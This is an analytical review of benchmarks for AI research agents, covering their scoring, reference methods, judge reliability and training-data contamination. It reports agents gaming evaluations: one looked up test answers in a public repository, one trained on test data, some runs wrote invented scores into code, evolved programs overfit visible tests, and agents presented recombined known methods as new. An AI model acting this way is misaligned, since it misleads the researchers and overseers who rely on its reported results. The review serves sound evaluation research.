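The team started with 10,800 preprints from 2026. To qualify, a paper needed a numerical goal, a measured baseline, a metric that a script can compute, a method that fits the computing budget, room for improvement and a licence that allows redistribution. That left 2,117 papers. The system attempted 213 of them before the team stopped it at 180 accepted tasks. Of the 33 failures, 14 came while the author agent was designing the task, one while the agent was building it, nine at the reproduction stage and nine in the final test. The team then replaced Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol and built 30 more tasks.

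Few of these tasks were right the first time. The author agent gets up to three attempts at repair in each stage, and 79% of the accepted tasks needed at least one. A model sorted the repair records by the faults they mention, often several at once:

- In 66%, a check could not detect the failure it was meant to catch.
- In 63%, the instructions were wrong or incomplete.
- In 54%, a check inspected a different copy of the code from the one that mattered.
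- In 37%, a program could raise its score without doing the intended work.

Two of these four faults are in the checks themselves, which is a particular problem for an automatic system because a broken check can approve a broken task. Agents have trouble with graders in other work too. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EvalResearchBench*, had agents design small tests whose results should agree with those of larger benchmarks. The agents found it hard to beat a sample of human-designed public tasks, and some of their tests cut answers short or let a few questions dominate a score.

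Building an accepted RSI-Forge task took a median of 170 million tokens, although nearly all of the input was stored text the model was rereading. The author agent typically used 82% of the tokens, the reviewer 14%, and the reproducer, whose work sets the score to beat, 3%.

### Scoring a weather estimate

Each task has a target score as well as a starting score. The target is a theoretical limit or the result of an idealised solution, perhaps one with information that the research agent lacks. The normalized score measures how far a program has moved from start to target:

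normalized score = (v − w) / (u − w)

Here v is the program's result on the held-out test, w is the starting solution's result and u is the target.

In one task, the agent estimates the state of a simulated weather system from noisy measurements of half its quantities and a small set of guesses about all of them. The starting solution uses an ensemble Kalman method, which corrects the unmeasured quantities based on how they vary with the measured ones across the guesses. With so few guesses, some of these correlations are accidental, so there is clear room for improvement. The agent can test its program on 160 development cases, and the grader uses 324 others from different simulation conditions.

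The starting solution has an average error of 1.786, the reimplemented method 1.390 and the target 1.156. The reimplemented method therefore scores

(1.390 − 1.786) / (1.156 − 1.786) = (−0.396) / (−0.630) ≈ 0.63

and an agent has to get above 0.63 to beat it.

On this scale, an agent that changes nothing gets zero. In ResearchGym, an agent that submitted the best baselines unchanged would have averaged 0.95. But both ends of the new scale depend on the author agent's choices. If it had written a worse starting solution with an error of 2.0, the reimplemented method would have scored 0.72 without being any better. The target may also be out of reach in one task and easy to pass in another, so a score of 0.8 can mean very different amounts of progress.

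### Twelve chances at each task

Wang and colleagues drew 120 of the 180 main tasks at random and gave them to four models in the same scaffold, Claude Code. Each run consisted of three sessions of up to an hour each. Each new session began with the last submission, the saved versions, the experiment log and the agent's notes, but not the earlier conversation. The agents could use the development set as often as they liked but received no held-out scores while working.

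| Model | Median score after session 1 | Median score after session 3 | Tasks where it beat the reimplemented method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.754 | 0.800 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.673 | 0.761 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.550 | 0.647 | 54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.129 | 0.332 | 24 |

In 68 of the 120 tasks (57%), at least one model beat the reimplemented method in at least one session. Each of the four models had three sessions per task, which gave twelve chances to beat the method, and a success counted even if the agent later made its program worse.

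The number of models mattered little. GPT-5.6 Sol alone beat the method in 65 tasks, and the other three models together added only three more. The models mostly succeeded on the same tasks, so the tasks seem to vary a lot in difficulty. The effect of running three sessions is harder to judge, but Opus 5 reached 94% of its final median score after the first.

Later sessions helped a lot in some runs. In one task, a simulated humanoid robot must choose where to step on terrain with stepping stones, stairs and gaps, and the score depends on how far it can get in six steps. Opus 5 scored 0.15 in its first session by rating each foothold by the best route that continued from it. In the second session, it averaged several of the best routes instead and scored 0.33. In the third, it found that some routes relied on footholds with too little ground around them. It removed those, went back to using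 the single best route, and scored 0.58.

The records also show agents being careless with evidence. In 139 sessions, the logs included both scores and their standard errors. Of the changes Haiku 4.5 accepted as improvements, 73% had a gain smaller than the standard error, compared with 44% for Opus 5. Some agents also submitted a worse program than one they had saved earlier.

### How strong is a reimplemented method?

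Mang and colleagues compared agents with the original authors' code, which works as well as those authors could make it. RSI-Forge takes its reference score from another agent's attempt to implement the paper's method, which may perform worse than the original.

The reproducer agent only has to beat the starting solution. It doesn't have to match the paper's results, and usually couldn't, because the task uses different data and less computing power. Of the 198 tasks that reached this stage, 189 passed. When Salunkhe and colleagues required agents to match a published number without the authors' code, the best agent succeeded on 15% of papers. They did not test Opus 5, which may be much better at this, but most of the difference probably comes from the easier standard. The stricter standard is hard for people too. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running human effort that reproduced 162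 of 255 papers without the authors' code.

In the experiment by Salunkhe and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 12% of the papers without code, yet it beat the reimplemented method in 45% of the RSI-Forge tasks. This suggests that some of the reimplementations were weaker than the published methods, because a model that can seldom get such methods to work would probably not improve on them so often at full strength.

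The research agent also has more freedom than the reproducer. If the reproducer chose a poor setting or left a bug in the method, a research agent could beat the reference score with much the same idea and better tuning. The median reference score was 0.46 in the 68 tasks where some model beat it and 0.76 in the other 52. Poor reimplementations would produce this pattern, but so would faithful reimplementations of methods that leave a lot of room for improvement. Where the authors have released their code, running it on the same tasks could help show which explanation is right.

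Even a perfect reimplementation would only be a reference for a smaller problem than the one in the source paper. One source paper used recordings of brain activity to predict which of 50 categories a person was responding to, with no training examples from those categories. The author agent kept the 50 categories but replaced the recordings with small artificial arrays, and the large pretrained models with a simple linear formula for the brain's response. An agent could find a method that works very well on this artificial data but fails on real brain recordings. Wang and colleagues accept that beating a reimplemented method does not establish an advance on the original problem.

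Some evidence suggests that agents won by more than adjusting settings. A model labelled 95% of the winning sessions as including other work, but that category covers repairing a program that wouldn't run and comparing alternatives, so the figure is weak evidence of new ideas. Some changes were substantial. One agent averaged over the plausible values of some unknown parameters, where the reimplemented method had used a single estimate. This is a real improvement in method, though one that many statisticians would try.

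### Where experts and model judges disagree

For 90 of the tasks, the team asked a specialist with a doctorate in the field to rate the task from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Three model judges used the same scale. These are the average ratings for six of the nine qualities and for all nine together:

| Quality | Experts | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Room to improve on the starting solution | 4.81 | 4.89 |
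| Telling better attempts from worse ones | 4.74 | 4.65 |
| Measuring the right quantity | 4.40 | 4.49 |
| Resistance to shortcuts | 4.09 | 4.67 |
| Faithfulness to the paper | 3.72 | 4.22 |
| Needing more than one idea | 3.09 | 3.98 |
| All nine qualities | 4.24 | 4.54 |

The experts and the judges agree that the tasks work as measuring instruments. They disagree most about whether a single change captures most of the possible gain on a task (a rating of 1) or progress takes several independent ideas (a rating of 5). The experts' average was 3.09, close to the middle rating, which means that the first change helps but leaves room for improvement.

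The experts had seen the research agents' scores and the judges had not, which may explain part of the gap. One expert gave the lowest rating to a task where a search method supplied with the task covered 69% of the distance to the target in about five minutes of processor time. The solver results somewhat support the experts' view, since the stronger models made most of their progress in the first session. But agents can also stop improving because they run out of ideas, so this does not prove that the tasks had no room left for improvement.

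In the brain-recording example, an expert rated faithfulness at 2, while the judges averaged 4.5. Someone who works with such recordings knows that much of the difficulty comes from noisy data and differences between people. A model comparing the task with the paper can see that the question, categories and metric match, but miss that the task leaves out those difficulties.

The same judges also rated 34 tasks from RSI-Exam, a hand-built benchmark. They rated RSI-Forge higher for telling attempts apart (4.65 against 2.64) and resisting shortcuts (4.67 against 3.92), but RSI-Exam higher for needing more than one idea (4.41 against 3.98). These scores may reflect a real advantage of automated construction in the routine parts of test design, such as measuring noise. But the system was built to check for several of these qualities, and one of the three judges used Claude Opus 5, the model that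 built these RSI-Forge tasks. The judges also rated RSI-Forge higher on resistance to shortcuts than the experts did.

So model judges are least reliable about the qualities that shrinking a paper is most likely to damage. Builders can't generate thousands of tasks and rely on models to discard the shallow ones. They would need experts, whose time the automation was meant to save. The expert ratings are also rough, because only one expert rated each task.

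### More tasks or closer copies

Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Scientist World*, built 1,000 tasks without any human review. Models from four families took turns building and checking each one. They also shrank the experiments. For example, a paper on training image models without a common stabilising step became a test on 50 categories of pictures. The builders used a median of 0.4 GPU hours per paper.

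Unlike RSI-Forge, this system compares the reimplemented method's score with the published one, but its automated check is loose. The two scores can differ by nearly a factor of two, or by nearly 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and still pass. A method with a published accuracy of 0.85 could pass with 0.56.

Agents beat the reimplemented method in 74% of attempts when they worked without the paper's method, and in 84% when they were given its code. Lu and colleagues describe the 74% as surpassing human researchers, which is too strong. The agents beat another agent's reimplementation of a scaled-down experiment, and could use up to 30 GPU hours to do so. The figure also comes from only ten of the cheaper tasks, because running every model on all 1,000 would have cost too much.

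*NatureBench* (2026) is closer to the hand-built designs. Agents construct the tasks, but a person confirms the critical corrections, and each task keeps the paper's own data and published score. The process is much more selective and produced 90 tasks from about 5,500 papers in Nature journals.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Human checks | Reference score | Success against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatureBench | 90 | Critical corrections | Published | 17.8% of tasks, best agent, by a set margin |
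| RSI-Forge | 210 | Expert ratings of 90 finished tasks | Reimplemented | 57% of 120 tasks, any of four models |
| Scientist World | 1,000 | None | Reimplemented | 74% of attempts on ten tasks |

Success rates rise as the tasks move further from the original papers. This may be because reimplemented methods on smaller problems are easier to beat, but the benchmarks also differ in their models, subjects and rules for success. For example, NatureBench's best agent used Claude Opus 4.7, which is older than Opus 5, and had to win by a margin.

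Having more tasks reduces the effect of luck. If the 120 RSI-Forge tasks are a random sample of what the system produces, the 95% confidence interval for its 57% runs from about 48% to 65%, far narrower than the interval for ResearchGym's five papers. But if most of the reimplementations are too weak, adding a thousand more tasks would only estimate more precisely how often agents beat weak reimplementations.

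This matters less for comparing agents with one another, since they all face the same reference score. Wang and colleagues could separate five of the six pairs among their four models, which would hardly have been possible with ResearchGym's five tasks. The models also ranked in the same order on the 30 tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol built, so Opus 5's lead did not come from working on tasks it had built itself.

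Large collections may also be good enough for training. Lu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on records of agents working on their tasks. Before and after training, the model proposed one idea for each of ten tasks left out of the training, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the ideas. On their scale, zero matches the reimplemented method and 100 is the typical size of a leading model's gain or loss. The median idea scored 41 before training and 106 afterwards. The rise is uncertain because there were so few ideas, but it suggests that a simplified task can still teach a model something about which ideas work.

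A smaller set of faithful tasks is better evidence for claims about beating human methods. A builder could also calibrate a large set by choosing twenty tasks at random, running the original authors' code on each, and reporting how often the reimplemented method performs worse than the original.

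## Benchmarks that hide less or hide something else

Garikaparthi and colleagues told their agent the withheld idea in only one run per task, which was too few to show how much hiding it had mattered. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Bench*, ran a larger test of the same question, with 60 research tasks from 11 sciences and 18 combinations of model and scaffold. They wrote several versions of each task, with the same data and scoring but different amounts of help. In one task, the agent has to predict how a two-dimensional physical system will change over time:

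| Version | What the agent receives in this task | Average score, all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | The equation, the numerical scheme and the steps of the solver | 50.9 |
| Method only | The type of equation and suitable numerical approaches | 29.1 |
| No method | The measurements and the goal | 26.6 |

Removing the detailed procedure lowered the agents' scores by 21.8 points, and removing the method as well lowered them by only another 2.5. GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort setting scored slightly higher without the method (51.6 against 49.6), though its scores varied by more than that between runs. Some agents lost more without the method, such as Kimi K3, which fell from 35.2 to 27.8.

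So most of these agents could choose a reasonable method but had trouble turning it into a complete working procedure. Withholding a method probably matters more in ResearchGym, because a capable model can often guess which established technique suits a problem, but it is much harder to guess a new idea like the split into directions and strengths that SD-LoRA introduced.

### Showing the agent the best known methods

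*MLS-Bench* hides no method. Each of its 140 tasks, from 12 areas of machine learning, comes with complete code for strong published methods, usually at least three, including the best that the team could reproduce. The agent has to write a better method. Remembering one of the published methods gives it no advantage, because it can already read the code.

One task is about optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. The agent sees code for three of them (AdamW, Lion and Muon) and tries to train a small language model better than they do. It can rewrite the optimizer and the schedule that sets the size of the adjustments. It can't change the network or the test, and the team keeps shared settings such as the batch size within fixed ranges.

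These limits make it easier to tell where a gain came from. In ResearchGym's one successful run, for example, they would have ruled out the possibility that part of the agent's lead came from training a different classifier.

The difficulty is deciding how much code the agent can edit. Too large an editable region lets the agent raise its score without improving the method, while a good method may not fit in one that is too small. The team's rule is to make the region just wide enough to fit every established strong method for the problem. Muon, for instance, treats weight matrices differently from other weights, so the region must include the code that sorts weights into groups.

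The team then writes each known method inside the region and runs it. If any method falls short of its published performance, the team revises the setup. This check is much stricter than the one in RSI-Forge, where a reimplemented method only had to beat a simple starting solution. It also tests the rest of the task, since a fault in the data or the grader would probably lower the scores of known methods too.

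The rule guarantees room only for methods that resemble earlier ones. An idea that required changing the optimizer and the network together would not fit in the optimizer task. When the team tried a wider region, agents often made irrelevant changes and their scores fell. The narrow region was therefore not limiting these agents, although it could still limit a better one.

There are three other safeguards:

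- Where the agent can change the network, the grader rejects any submission with too many trainable parameters. Removing this limit did not consistently raise average scores, but a few oversized submissions then beat the best human method.
- Each task tests the method in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes.
- If the original experiment is too expensive, the team shrinks it as little as possible and checks that the known methods still rank in their published order. With only three methods, a random order would pass this check one time in six.

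### Below the methods they were shown

On each metric, the worst known method scores 0 and the best scores 50. If the metric has a natural limit, such as 100% accuracy, reaching it scores 100. The formula is

score = 100 × ((x − worst) / (limit − worst))^γ

where x is the agent's result and γ is whatever value gives the best known method exactly 50. If the worst method gets 70% accuracy and the best gets 80%, γ is about 0.63. An agent with 82% then scores 56, and one with 78% scores 43.

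The team combines scores across settings with a geometric mean, which gives a lower result when scores are uneven. Scores of 60, 50 and 10 have an ordinary average of 40 but a geometric mean of 31. A zero in any setting makes the score for the whole task zero.

Each agent had at most 20 actions, of which up to three could be test runs. These are the final scores for the three strongest of the five models, with the areas where at least one of them did better than the best human methods and two where they did badly:

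| Area | Best human methods | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization and theory | 41.3 | 50.1 | 42.9 | 45.4 |
| Robotics | 41.7 | 45.6 | 31.9 | 21.1 |
| Deep learning | 41.3 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.6 |
| Language models | 43.7 | 35.0 | 43.8 | 34.7 |
| AI for science | 43.3 | 28.2 | 34.4 | 23.1 |
| Trustworthy learning | 45.6 | 27.6 | 33.5 | 39.4 |
| Average of all 12 areas | 42.6 | 36.0 | 34.9 | 27.8 |

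The human average is below 50 because the best method on one metric or setting is often not the best on another. The agents' clearest success was in optimization and theory, where all three models scored above the human methods. Gemini's lead in language models is only 0.1 points, too small to be meaningful.

An agent that resubmitted the strongest method it had been shown would have averaged 42.6, more than any of the five agents achieved. But the instructions, as in ResearchGym, asked for a new method, so this would not have been a proper answer.

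Three tests are also very few for developing a method. Opus 4.6 scored 28.1 on its first test and 36.0 with its final submission, so it might have improved further with more tests. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do considerably better.

### Invention, tuning and more help

In a separate experiment, the team asked agents to improve performance through engineering instead of inventing a method. The three weaker models scored higher this way, especially after several rounds of testing, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored about the same under both sets of instructions. The team concludes in its abstract that agents find tuning easier than invention, but the experiment supports this only for the weaker models.

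The stronger models may have been doing similar work under both sets of instructions. Experts who read the submissions noted that Opus 4.6 tended to tune carefully rather than redesign a network. They also found that agents combined parts of the methods they had been shown and presented the combination as new. Entirely new components were rare, and the agents seldom explained why these components should help.

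The team also measured how closely each submission's code resembled each known method. Submissions that resembled the stronger methods tended to score higher, and the pattern was statistically significant for the three weaker models. This is a drawback of showing the methods, because a decent score may mean only that the agent copied a strong one. Only a score above the best known method is good evidence that the agent added something.

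Giving the agents web search, detailed reasoning from the papers behind the known methods, or background theory from textbooks helped only a little. Any gains were no larger than those from ordinary rounds of testing and revision. As in *ASI-Bench*, a lack of knowledge about methods did not seem to be the agents' main problem.

The team extended the search by generating many independent proposals, allowing more rounds of experiments, evolving a population of programs, and retraining a model on its own results. The first two often raised scores on easier tasks but soon stopped helping. On a harder deep-learning task, extra search never matched the score of the best human method.

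The team hid one of the three test settings for the evolving programs and the retrained model. Scores on the two visible settings held steady or rose, while the score on the hidden one fell. The search had found programs that suited the visible tests, which would have looked like progress on an ordinary benchmark with one setting.

### Handing over the whole paper

In *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) give the agent the paper itself, along with its code, data and published score, and ask it to improve on that score. They started from about 380 papers published since January 2024. Workers had 15 to 20 minutes to install each paper's code, find its data and start training. The team kept the 48 papers that passed and would train within 24 hours on one GPU.

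The agent has to beat the paper's own method, as in FrontierCS 2, but it can read and reuse that method. The table shows how often agents succeeded:

| Model and scaffold | Successful 6-hour runs | Successful 12-hour runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, standard scaffold | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5, search scaffold | 33.9% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, standard scaffold | 24.5% | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, search scaffold | 30.2% | 19.8% |

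The search scaffold explores several versions of a solution, returns to earlier ones when a change fails, and analyses failures before trying again. It more than tripled GPT-5's success rate but helped Claude Sonnet 4 much less. All of GPT-5's success rates here are higher than in ResearchGym. A change of scaffold alone can have an effect this large, so the higher rates may not be due to GPT-5's access to the paper.

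Longer runs also meant fewer attempts, because the team gave each task the same total time. GPT-5 with the search scaffold succeeded at least once on 30 of the 48 tasks when it had four 6-hour runs per task, and on 27 when it had two 12-hour runs.

Any improvement on the published score, however small, counts as a success, and the team did not assess whether the agent's change was new. Success also depended heavily on the paper. GPT-5 with the search scaffold succeeded in every run on a task about generating artificial housing data, but no agent improved on any of the three papers that used the CIFAR image collections. Researchers have competed on CIFAR for years, so there was probably less room for improvement.

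The average improvements, such as the roughly 10% for GPT-5 with the search scaffold, are misleading. In every configuration, five tasks supplied more than half of the total gain, and in six of the eight configurations, the median task showed no improvement.

Moukpe and colleagues also checked for invented results, for instance by looking for scores written directly into the code and for missing training logs. They flagged 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4's 12-hour runs with the standard scaffold, but none of the runs with the search scaffold. They do not know why the scaffolds differed, and they did not measure how often their checks are wrong.

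### A dataset without any code

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) withholds more than ResearchGym does. Its 20 tasks come from 17 papers that report the best published result on some dataset. The agent receives the problem, the data and the scoring script, but not baseline code, the best published result or the method that achieved it. In one task, the agent has to estimate how closely related two sentences are, and the best published result is a correlation of 0.854 with the correct ratings.

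Without a starter repository, the agent has to make every choice itself, including the type of model and how to train it. This tests whether it can build a whole system with fewer clues from existing code, but also makes failure more likely. Between them, the first 14 agents, which used models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, beat the record on only four of the 20 tasks. Only a little over half of all submissions were valid.

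The normalized score gives more credit for improvements near the top of the scale:

normalized score = (φ(agent) − φ(worst)) / (φ(record) − φ(worst))

where φ(s) = −log₁₀|s − best possible score|. Suppose the record is 90% accuracy, the worst agent got 50% and the agent in question got 80%. Simple proportions would give it 0.75, but this formula gives 0.57, because the agent still makes twice as many errors as the record-holder. The result also depends on the other agents, since a new and even worse one would raise everyone else's score.

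The best of the first 14 agents averaged about 0.40 by this measure. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, reached 0.684 with a newer open model, Qwen3.6-27B. They then had the agent write 15 possible next steps at a time and used the same model to pick which to run. This raised the average to 0.711, and allowing small trial experiments before each choice raised it to 0.729.

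They also estimated how much the agent could gain from better choices, by running all 15 options at each step and continuing with the one that did best on validation data. This gave 0.748. Even with nearly perfect choices, the agent would have stayed well below the published records, so the options themselves or its search method must also have limited it.

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) built a system that ran up to eight agents at once, each with its own GPU, for about 72 hours, which is 24 times the GPU time that Lupidi and colleagues had allowed. It beat the record on 11 of the 20 tasks. The team then read the code for all of its solutions and found problems in five of the 11.

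The most serious case was in a task about answering questions on company finances. The agent downloaded the dataset's public repository, found the test answers and built a table to look them up. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a record of 0.78. In another task, the agent trained on examples from the test set. In the other three, it used pretrained models that had probably seen the benchmark or had already learned a very similar task.

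The choice of a pretrained model matters more when there is no baseline code to build on. Choosing a good one is a normal part of engineering, but the model may already contain the answers. All but one of the record-beating language results that relied on a large pretrained model raised some concern of this kind. The exception was on a task that involves working out what a pronoun refers to.

The six clean successes were that pronoun task, a forecast of ride-share data and four predictions of molecular properties. The agents improved on the records by 6% to 29%. In one molecular task, they cut the error from 0.033 to 0.023 by averaging several copies of a known type of network and adding a simple formula based on the atoms' positions.

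Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe this as typical of Kaggle competitions and not a fundamental advance. The ride-share forecast, for example, averaged eight models. A paper that introduces a new method often reports a single model, so beating its score with eight doesn't show that the agent's method is better. *MLS-Bench*'s limit on parameters is meant to prevent such gains.

### Hiding a finding instead of a method

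Much research aims to learn how something behaves rather than to improve a score. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this kind of research by hiding a paper's findings. Its 30 main tasks come from studies of language models' behaviour. The agent gets the research question, the data and the evaluation criteria, and has to design the experiments and draw a conclusion.

One question is how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The original study found a U-shaped pattern, with accuracy highest when the information was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. An agent that reports only average accuracy misses this finding, even if its numbers are correct.

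To score a conclusion, a language model splits it and the paper's findings into single claims and compares the two lists. The score is F1, as in ResearchGym's materials task. If three of an agent's five claims are correct and they cover three of the paper's four findings, precision is 60%, recall is 75% and F1 is about 67%. People checked a third of the reference cases, and the automatic scores matched their judgments fairly well.

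Claude Code with Sonnet 4 had the best average, 46.7, and Codex with GPT-5 averaged 41.9. Most of these runs took place in August 2025, so the models are now old. Results also varied a lot between runs on the same task.

The agents did best when the question implied the experiment. The best score on the question about long texts was 91.7, but no agent scored above 34.2 on the question drawn from a study of racial bias in medical advice. That study removed every sign of a patient's race from the clinical notes, then added back a single label and compared the model's answers. The agents added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race, so they could not isolate the label's effect.

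Most of the errors in FIRE-Bench came from planning the experiments or drawing conclusions, and fewer came from writing and running code. ResearchGym's agents failed more often in execution, but this is compatible with FIRE-Bench's result because FIRE-Bench's main tasks mostly involve querying an existing model, and runs usually finished within an hour. When the team added ten tasks from computer vision and the study of neural networks, average scores fell below 25, and programming and running the experiments became the main problem on the heavier tasks.

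An agent might also lose points for finding something true that the paper missed. The team judged only 5% to 11% of the agents' incorrect claims to be plausible alternatives. Most contradicted the paper or were irrelevant to the question. But if the paper were wrong, an agent would lose points for correctly contradicting it.

The agents may also have known some findings from training. The team compared studies published before and after the models' training data ended, within groups of similar difficulty, and found that the agents did not do consistently better on the older ones. Each group had at most eight tasks, so the comparison could have missed a modest advantage.

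### Hiding the better optimizers

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) describes a test that hides the best optimizers from agents, whereas *MLS-Bench* shows agents the best ones its team could reproduce. The test uses the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps (updates of the model's weights) as possible.

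The agents started with a well-tuned baseline that needs 3,290 steps. They knew that a better method existed but had no internet access, so they could not look up the human record of 2,600 steps. Each run had eight H200 GPUs, and the longest lasted more than eight days. A program counted as an improvement only if its average over eight training runs with fixed random seeds reached the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand times.

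Prime Intellect made 153 runs with 18 models. These are some of the best results, with the share of the gap between the baseline and the human record that each model closed:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result in steps | Time to best result | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
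| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

For most models, the team started at least three runs and continued only the most promising one, so these are best results, not averages. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours. At that point Fable 5 was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5, so its much larger final lead may partly reflect the longer run. The gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is far too large to explain this way.

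None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The successful changes all resembled published techniques, such as limiting the size of weight updates or averaging the weights near the end of training. The models may have learned about these techniques before the test. Even a model that closed the whole gap might have done so by combining known ideas, as the people who set the record may have done to some extent.

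Almost every model found similar ideas, but the best ones ran their experiments better. Weaker models often rejected an idea after one failed attempt, and sometimes their own programming error had caused the failure. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice this way. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments, removed changes that had stopped helping, and retried failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Opus 5 got a new best result from a setting it had adjusted before.

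The instructions slightly overstated how much results vary by chance. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agents measured the variation themselves, and most of those runs ranked near the top of the table. In 42 runs, they also noticed that repeating a training run with the same random seed gives a slightly different result. Because this variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, an agent can detect smaller improvements by comparing two programs on the same seed.

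The test also provides some evidence about the effect of withholding. In earlier experiments, Prime Intellect's agents could see other people's entries and may have focused too much on them. A few runs with a paper-search tool suggested that agents were slightly more creative without it. Hiding known solutions may therefore encourage agents to explore, although in this test they mostly arrived at known ideas.

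### What each design isolates

The table compares these designs with ResearchGym. Its last column gives the ability each score reflects most directly, though almost every task also requires the agent to write working code.

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What the builders hide | What counts as success | Ability it isolates best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchGym | Older methods, data, grader | The paper's new method | Beating the best older method | Improving on earlier work without the published solution |
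| ASI-Bench | Data, goal and varying amounts of guidance | The procedure, then the method | A high score on the required results | Choosing a method and carrying it out, by comparing versions |
| MLS-Bench | Code for the best reproducible methods | No known method | Beating those methods across several settings | Improving one component |
| DeltaML-Bench | The paper, its code, data and score | Nothing from the paper | Any gain over the published score | Improving existing research code |
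| AIRS-Bench | Problem, data, scoring script | Baseline code, the record and its method | Matching or beating the record | Building a complete system |
| FIRE-Bench | Research question, data, evaluation criteria | The experimental design and the finding | Conclusions that match the paper's | Designing experiments and interpreting results |
| Prime Intellect's speedrun | A tuned baseline and a strict test | Better known optimizers | Fewer training steps | Running a long series of noisy experiments |

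## Prior knowledge, leaks and shortcuts

An agent may still get the withheld method after the builders delete it from the repository. The agent's model may have been trained on the paper, the agent may find the paper online during the run, or the remaining files may reveal the method. The agent then has a replication task, which is easier than the task the builders intended.

### What GPT-5 could have read

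Garikaparthi and colleagues chose recent papers to keep the withheld methods out of the training data. They cite 30 September 2024 as GPT-5's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data is supposed to end, and they used only conferences that published their proceedings in 2025. But researchers often post a paper on arXiv, a public website for preprints, months before a conference publishes it. The first preprints came out on these dates:

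| Task | First preprint | Time after GPT-5's cutoff | Citations by October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 21 October 2024 | 3 weeks | 17 |
| Replay | 23 October 2024 | 3 weeks | 8 |
| Continual learning | 22 January 2025 | Nearly 4 months | 24 |
| Time series | 5 June 2025 | 8 months | 0 |
| Materials | 9 June 2025 | 8 months | 0 |

The team noticed the two October preprints but still concluded that the models could not have seen any of the methods. This is probably right for GPT-5, but the margin is only three weeks, and the conclusion depends on the stated cutoff being exact and on the later stages of training using no newer text.

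GPT-5's ordinary runs show no sign of prior knowledge of these two papers. On the replay task, no agent trained a generative model, and on the retrieval task, none selected matches the way the withheld method does. This is weak evidence, because a model can fail to use a method it could describe. Asking the model, without tools or task files, to describe each paper's method would be a more direct test.

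The one run that beat a withheld method was on the time-series task, whose paper appeared eight months after the cutoff. The agent's method also differed from the withheld one, so the agent is very unlikely to have succeeded by remembering that paper.

Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex are newer than GPT-5, and the team gives no training cutoff for either, so their training data may include some of the papers. If so, this did not help them much, since all their valid scores were below the baselines. GPT-5 also stayed below the baselines when the team gave it the core ideas. Contamination therefore probably raised the 2025 scores very little. It could matter much more for today's models, which are better at turning a memorized idea into a working program.

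### Looking the method up

ResearchGym let its agents search the web, as a human researcher would, but limited the search tool to pages published before a certain date and blocked 160 addresses connected with the source papers, about 30 per task. Of these, 57 were on arXiv, 31 on mirrors and archives, 21 on official proceedings sites, 19 on authors' and project pages, 16 on GitHub and 16 on sites that index academic papers.

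The filter's date is October 2024 in the paper's main text but 31 December 2024 in the appendix. The appendix is more likely to be right because it shows the full timestamp that the team sent to the search service.

The discrepancy makes no difference for three of the tasks, because their papers came out in 2025. But a filter set to 31 December would let through the retrieval and replay papers, and only the blocked addresses would then keep the agent from reaching them. A filter set to 1 October would have excluded both.

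Blocking web addresses is a weaker defence than a date filter because somebody has to find every page that reveals the method. A later paper may summarise the method, or someone may copy the code into a repository with another name. Claude Code's search tool had no date filter, so blocking addresses was the only defence.

The agents also had other ways to get information. They fully controlled their own machines, and the team gave them access to Semantic Scholar, a service for following citations and downloading papers. The paper describes the date filter and the blocked addresses only as limits on web search.

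These gaps probably had little effect, because the agents seldom searched. A more resourceful agent, like the one that found the test answers to an AIRS-Bench task in a public repository, would be harder to contain.

### Recognising the paper from the task files

Removing traces of the withheld method from the files protects much less against a model that was trained on the paper than against one that wasn't. A method name left in a settings file means little to a model that has never encountered it, but it may be enough for a model trained on the paper to recall the method. Even if the builders remove every such name, the task description still states the paper's problem, names its datasets and lists its baselines' scores to two decimal places. A model trained on the *SD-LoRA* paper might recognise its results table from the remaining rows.

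It can be hard to tell afterwards where an agent got something. The retrieval code had branches labelled "tcr" after the withheld method, and the team removed them. When they later gave the agent a hint about the core idea, it built a version that their notes call "TCR". The name could have come from a trace in the files, the hint or the model's memory, or it could be a coincidence, since TCR is a natural abbreviation for test-time cross-modal retrieval.

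### Why the tasks age

If a model's training data includes text from after mid-2025, it could include all five source papers. It could also include other papers that cite them and often summarise their methods.

The ResearchGym paper, published in February 2026, is an even more convenient source. For each task, it summarises the withheld method and explains what the agents' attempts lacked. The team also released their code and the full records of the agents' runs. This lets other researchers check the results, but a newer model may have been trained on both the answers and an analysis of earlier mistakes.

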